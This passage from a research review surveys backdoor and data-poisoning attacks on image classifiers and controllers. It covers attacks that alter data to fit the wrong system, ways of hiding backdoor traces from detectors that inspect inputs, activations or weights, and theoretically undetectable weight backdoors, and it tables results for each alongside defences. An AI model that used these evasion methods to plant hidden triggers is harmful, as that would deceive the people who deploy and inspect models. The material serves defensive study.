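| Dog running | 637 → 478 | 607 | 0.051 → 0.052 | 0.052 → 0.064 |
| Humanoid running | 584 → 515 | 567 | 0.051 → 0.053 | 0.049 → 0.063 |
| Robot arm pushing | 1,784 → 1,641 | 1,476 | 0.080 → 0.081 | 0.080 → 0.171 |

The arm task gives the clearest evidence of stealth but poor evidence of harm, since the attack lowered the return by 8% while random changes lowered it by 17%. The poisoned model's prediction error in use also doubled, which a running check on the deployed model could detect. Hu and colleagues do not claim that the poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one, and they point out that such an alarm may come after the harm.

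Their basic attack also makes neighbouring records inconsistent. When the data form a continuous recording, each intermediate state appears twice, as the outcome of one step and the start of the next. The basic attack changes only the outcome, so a defender who compares the two copies will find a mismatch however small the change is. A second version alters both copies and favours altered states from which the model still predicts the following state. Altering 5% of the transitions this way lowered the return for a walking humanoid from 868 to 784.

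### Data that fit the wrong system

More observations help only if the attacked data differ from everything the defender considers normal. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this. An engineer designs a controller from a system's recorded states and inputs, without knowing the system's exact equations. To check the data, the engineer finds the best-fitting linear model, adds up the squared residuals, scaled by the normal noise, and treats the data as anomalous if the total is large.

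The attacker applies the same transformation to every recorded state, so that the altered data fit a different system as well as the original data fit the real one. The simplest case is reversing the sign of every state. Suppose the next state is 0.9 times the current state plus the input, and an engineer using the clean data would set the input to −0.5 times the state. The state would then shrink to 0.4 times its value at each step. In the reversed data, inputs appear to move the state in the opposite direction, so the engineer sets the input to +0.5 times the state instead. On the real system, the state then grows by 40% at each step.

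The transformation leaves the anomaly score unchanged for any data and any length of recording. Tsuboi and colleagues consider linear transformations that may vary over time and add an offset. They prove, under their assumptions, that the only ones with this property are fixed over time and act like rotations or reflections once each direction is scaled by its noise.

They tested the attack on a model of a vehicle suspension. The spectral radius gives the factor by which disturbances eventually grow or shrink per step, so a value above 1 means that the system is unstable:

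| Attack | Size of the change | Spectral radius | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.924 | About 0 |
| Small norm budget | 1.46 | 1.143 | 3,010 |
| Large norm budget | 21.35 | 1.234 | 22,100 |
| Score-preserving | 23.17 | 2.674 | About 0 |
| Score-preserving, with a size term | 8.99 | 0.990 | About 0 |

A limit on size would exclude the most damaging attack in the table, which is also the one that the anomaly score cannot detect. However, the score-preserving attack needs large changes. When the size term was strong enough to reduce the change to 8.99, this attack no longer made the system unstable. The attack with the small norm budget destabilized it with a much smaller change.

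The guarantee also depends on what the engineer knows. Tsuboi and colleagues assume that the engineer knows nothing about how inputs affect the system. An engineer who knows that braking slows a car would reject data in which the car speeds up under braking. Their attacker knows the true system, the design method and the noise, and can alter every recorded state. Readings from a single trustworthy sensor could contradict the false data.

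## Hidden from one inspection, visible to another

Backdoors are a good test of whether a stealth term hides an attack from inspection in general, because they leave traces in several places. The trigger changes the image, the model's internal activations respond to it, and the weights store the rule that links the trigger to the attacker's label. A stealth term usually limits only one of these traces.

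In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured all three for ten backdoor attacks. They call each measurable difference a footprint. They distinguish footprints from true stealth, which nobody can measure directly because no set of tests covers every possible inspection.

### Three places to look

For inputs, one simple metric is the L2 norm of the difference between an image and its copy with the trigger.

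The silhouette score measures how clearly the activations of poisoned and clean examples form separate groups. Suppose a poisoned image's activations are an average distance of 2 from those of other poisoned images and 8 from those of clean images. Its score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. If both distances were 5, the score would be 0, and the two groups would overlap.

One metric for inspecting weights is an upper limit on how much a channel's output can change when its input moves by one unit. A channel is one of the pattern detectors in a convolutional layer. For the linear classifier in earlier sections, whose weights had an L2 norm of 4, the limit would be 4. A backdoor that runs through a few channels tends to make them unusually sensitive. On CIFAR-10, a clean ResNet-18 scored 6.09, while one backdoored with DFBA, an attack that uses a single channel in each layer, scored 17.8.

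A tester can calculate this last metric from the weights alone. Nearly all the others require the trigger or a list of the poisoned examples. A large footprint therefore shows that evidence exists, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger may not find it.

### Ten attacks in five families

Tajalli and colleagues used four image datasets and three network designs, with ResNet-18 for the main comparison. The attacks fall into five families:

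- patch and blend attacks add a fixed patch or a faint overlay;
- imperceptible attacks warp the image slightly or reduce its range of colours;
- adaptive attacks try to keep poisoned activations close to clean ones;
- clean-label attacks poison only images that keep their correct labels;
- supply-chain attackers control the training or edit the finished model.

The table gives the study's summary for each family. The numbers are average percentile ranks for the two attacks in the order listed, where 0 is the smallest footprint on a dataset and 1 the largest:

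| Family | Attacks | Inputs | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and blend | BadNets, Blend | Low to mixed (0.37, 0.62) | High (0.70, 0.59) | High (0.69, 0.45) |
| Imperceptible | WaNet, BppAttack | Low (0.31, 0.15) | Mixed (0.56, 0.67) | Mixed to high (0.69, 0.70) |
| Adaptive | Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend | Mixed (0.57, 0.69) | Low (0.23, 0.34) | Mixed (0.52, 0.40) |
| Clean-label | Narcissus, Grond | High (0.89, 0.42) | Low to mixed (0.37, 0.33) | Low (0.38, 0.19) |
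| Supply-chain | DFST, DFBA | Mixed (0.86, 0.27) | High (0.87, 1.00) | Mixed to high (0.52, 0.91) |

No attack had a small footprint in inputs, activations and weights at once. BppAttack had the smallest footprint in inputs, Adap-Patch in activations and Grond in weights. Grond was the most balanced, but it still ranked at 0.42 in inputs, where it did worst. The family labels are rough. For example, the supply-chain family's "mixed" input footprint combines one of the largest footprints with one of the smallest.

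Metrics for the same place tended to rank the attacks similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.66 for inputs, 0.57 for activations and 0.27 for weights. Between places, the averages were −0.11 for inputs and activations, −0.24 for inputs and weights, and 0.35 for activations and weights. Tajalli and colleagues take the negative correlation between inputs and weights as a sign that less noticeable triggers can require more noticeable changes to the weights. This evidence is weak because the study covers only ten attacks and the 95% interval runs from −0.41 to 0.07. It is much clearer that a small footprint in one place is poor evidence of a small one in another.

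Even when an inspector looks only at inputs, the result depends on which images they see. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch's trigger has an L2 norm of 2.06 in the training data and 6.77 in live use, so someone who checks the dataset sees only the weaker version.

The results for activations carried over well to VGG-16, another convolutional network, but less well to ViT-Small, a transformer, partly because some attacks barely worked on it. WaNet succeeded 22% of the time and BppAttack 3%. The weight metrics rely on convolutional channels, so the study has no weight results for the transformer.

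### Quiet because the attack failed

A backdoor can seem well hidden when the model has failed to learn it. When Tajalli and colleagues cut the poisoned share of Tiny-ImageNet from 5% to 0.3%, BppAttack's success rate fell from 98.4% to 4.7%, and a measure of how far the trigger shifts the model's activations fell from 1.36 to 0.05. Without the success rate, the smaller shift could be mistaken for stealth.

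The same warning applies to the adaptive attacks, which had the lowest activation footprints as a family. Their success rates varied widely:

| Attack | Poisoned share | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | 5% | 30.1% | 66.7% | 41.6% | 20.2% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 5% | 53.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% |
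| Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 54.4% |

Adap-Patch left the weakest trace in activations of any attack, but its success rate exceeded 60% in only two of eight cases. To test whether the trace was weak only because the attack failed, Tajalli and colleagues repeated its most successful case 14 times, with three different target labels. The success rate never fell below 71.5%, and the silhouette score stayed between 0.02 and 0.20, compared with at least 0.37 for 28 models with other backdoors.

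Adap-Patch can therefore work and still score low, but the comparison favours it because 0.3% of its data was poisoned, compared with 5% for the other models. A smaller share can lower the score by itself. Blend's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.47 to 0.28 when the share dropped from 5% to 0.3%. The repeated Adap-Patch runs overlapped with the other attacks on the measure of how far activations shift.

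Attacks could keep their footprint in inputs small with almost no loss of success, since BppAttack and DFBA did so and still had success rates close to 100%. The attacks with the smallest footprints in activations and weights had lower success rates.

### A term for activations

An attacker who controls the training can add a term for activations directly. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the model's activations whether an image carries the trigger. The model minimises

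classification loss − λ × discriminator's loss

The classification loss covers the correct labels of clean images and the attacker's label for triggered ones, so it includes both the benign-behaviour term and the goal term. The last part of the objective rewards the model when the discriminator fails to distinguish triggered activations from clean ones. As the two networks train against each other, these activations become harder to tell apart.

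Tan and Shokri put a white 4 × 4 square in the corner of 5% of the training images, and tested two defences that use activations to filter the training data. Spectral signatures removes the examples that stand out most along the direction in which activations vary most. Activation clustering splits the examples of each label into two groups and discards the suspicious one. After filtering, they trained a new model on the remaining data. These are the ranges over two datasets and two network designs:

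| Defence | Backdoor success after retraining, without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0% to 1.5% | 90% to 97% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 1.9% | 74% to 96% |

Another defence removes the neurons that respond most to the trigger. On CIFAR-10, it eliminated the backdoor only after accuracy had fallen to 20%. Evading this defence took the attacker 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the two filters.

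The filters failed because they used activations from the attacker's model. A defender who has the training data could train a new network on it and filter with that network's activations, which the attacker's term would not have shaped. The results without the term suggest that the filters would then work. The term also left the white square visible.

Defenders can also stop comparing triggered activations with clean ones. An earlier detector, MMBD, searches for an input that gives one label the largest possible lead over the others, and repeats this for every label. The attacker's label often reaches an unusually large lead, but so can an innocent label with distinctive features. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, therefore search for the input that minimises

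−lead of the label + λ × similarity to the label's ordinary features

They learn the ordinary features from ten clean images per label. The defender is now minimising a weighted sum much like the attacker's.

A linear example shows why the penalty helps. Suppose an innocent label has weights (3, 0, 0) and the attacker's label has weights (0, 2, 1), where the final 1 comes from the trigger. For inputs of length 1, the highest scores are 3 and 2.24, so the innocent label looks more suspicious. If the search cannot use each label's ordinary features, the highest scores become 0 for the innocent label and 1 for the attacker's.

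On CIFAR-10 models with a patch backdoor that redirects one class, the penalty raised the detection rate from 66% to 96% and reduced the false positive rate from 14% to 4%. The detector identified Adap-Blend, which also tries to make poisoned and clean activations overlap, in 98% of trials on ten models. It might not do as well against Tan and Shokri's term, because an attacker who controls the training can match activations more closely than one who only poisons data. When WaNet and BppAttack redirected a single class, the detector identified only 20% and 36% of the backdoored models.

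Yang and colleagues then designed an attack against their own detector. They used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target label, since the detector ignores features that the two share. Strengthening the trigger reduced detection only from 100% to 90%, and by then the dog's features were clearly visible in the images.

A simpler change helped the attacker more. Yang and colleagues added the trigger to images from classes the attacker did not want to redirect, and kept their correct labels. This works like a benign-behaviour term for triggered images. With the patch backdoor, the model wrongly gave the target label to 25% of such images, down from 54%, and detection fell from 96% to 70%.

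### A term for weights

Grond limits the trace a backdoor leaves in a model's weights. During training, it penalises or replaces channels that become too sensitive, which spreads the trigger's influence over more channels. Xu and Picek, two of the tri-space study's four authors, also helped design Grond.

Grond scored low on the sensitivity metric, as intended. In 15 runs on CIFAR-10, its scores ranged from 3.44 to 4.60, while the lowest score among the 28 models with other backdoors was 6.04. Its success rate was at least 80% in every run, so the low scores do not come from failed backdoors. On the other datasets, its success rate was lower, at 59% to 76%, even with the larger poisoned share.

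Grond's score was also well below the clean model's 6.09 on CIFAR-10, and below the clean score on two of the other three datasets. A defender who looks only for overly sensitive channels would miss this, but one who also checks for unusually insensitive channels might catch it. Scores on this metric vary by about 17% between training runs, so the defender would need several clean models to know what is normal.

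Grond's trigger spreads over the image and changes pixel values by up to about 9/255 on three of the datasets and 17/255 on Tiny-ImageNet. Even 9/255 is slightly above the 8/255 at which most prepared viewers noticed noise in bird photographs. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's LPIPS, the perceptual distance from the clean image, was 15 times BppAttack's but lower than the BadNets patch's. The high input footprint of the clean-label family comes mostly from Narcissus. As Grond's results show, an attack whose objective includes a term for weights can still leave a moderate footprint in inputs.

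### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

These results concern particular attacks and tests, so a better test might catch what current ones miss. The opposing view is that an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, even one that reads all the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a version of this in 2022 for single-layer networks with random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to trained image classifiers.

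Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only the fully connected layers at the end of a network. The attacker picks a secret direction s that involves only k of a layer's d inputs, and designs a trigger that pushes the activations along it. The attacker then selects some columns of weights, each of which feeds one output, and adds to each column

random noise + ξ × s

The noise has a standard deviation of τ in every coordinate, and ξ is a random number with a standard deviation of σ. In the last layer, the target label gets the largest ξ, so the trigger raises that label's score most. Clean images should have little activation along s, so the planted part should hardly affect them.

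The proof compares this model with a reference model that has the noise but not the planted part. Let θ = σ²/τ², and take a layer with 512 inputs and θ = 3. The changes have four times the reference variance along s, but the total variance over all coordinates rises only from 512 to 515 in units of τ². A defender who knew s could easily measure the difference. Without knowing s, the defender faces about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of 22 inputs.

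Faster methods than trying every choice exist, but theorists conjecture that none is efficient when θ is small enough. This is the sparse PCA problem. In the version that Choudhary and colleagues use, k is at most about √d and θ grows more slowly than

k × √(log d / number of altered columns)

If the conjecture holds, every efficient detector flags backdoored models and reference models at almost the same rate, and the gap shrinks to zero as the layers get wider. The total variation distance between the two kinds of model may still be large, so a detector with unlimited computing time could do better. The theorem gives no figure for the gap at any particular width.

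The choice of reference model matters as much as the conjecture. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the reference model because the added noise hardly changes the model's answers. In their tests, the reference model gave the same answer as the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of images. But the theorem does not rule out a check that flags both models because of the noise. If such a check existed, its false alarms would be on models with added noise, and perhaps few honest developers publish those.

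### What the experiments measured

Choudhary and colleagues tested three networks on three datasets, with ten runs for each combination. Six of the nine combinations show the range. The last column gives the backdoor's success rate after they retrained the altered layers on a few hundred clean images:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Noise only | Backdoored | Success rate | After retraining |
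|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% | Over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | Over 99% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| House numbers, ViT | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |

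An accuracy test is efficient, and it would often tell the backdoored model from the reference for several of these networks. Under the theorem, no efficient test can tell the two apart once the layers are wide enough, so the tested models do not yet behave as predicted.

The planted part is also large. For ResNet-18, with k = 22 and ten altered columns, the threshold formula gives about 17, but θ was between about 9,200 and 25,600. Choudhary and colleagues consider this compatible with the theorem because θ/k does not grow with the width of the layer. At the tested size, however, the planted part of a column is typically at least four times as long as the noise, and all the planted parts lie along one line. A defender who knows the original weights, as the proof allows, could subtract them and find the line with ordinary PCA, which computes the direction of greatest variance.

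Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger. Pooled over the nine combinations, their results were:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Reference models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 33% | 34% |
| FeatureRE | 32% | 31% |
| UNICORN | 31% | 17% |

The first two were no better than guessing, while UNICORN seems to have had a small advantage. These detectors are a weak test. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, UNICORN found only 54% of ordinary patch backdoors that redirected every class, and wrongly flagged 48% of clean models.

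The guarantee also covers only the weights. The trigger can change each pixel by up to 24/255, three times the usual budget in robustness tests, so someone who inspects the inputs may notice it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should work on removing backdoors without first detecting them, and cite theoretical work on this by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025). Their own retraining test nearly eliminated some backdoors but left others intact after 20 passes through the clean images. Accuracy did not reliably show whether retraining had worked. On CIFAR-10, the small convolutional network's accuracy recovered from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, but the backdoor still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

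A defender could go further and replace the final layers. Sparse Backdoor changes only those layers, and in ResNet-18 and ViT it changes only one. Training a new layer from random weights would discard everything the attacker planted there, whether or not anyone could detect it. Choudhary and colleagues did not test this defence, and it would not remove a backdoor in earlier layers.
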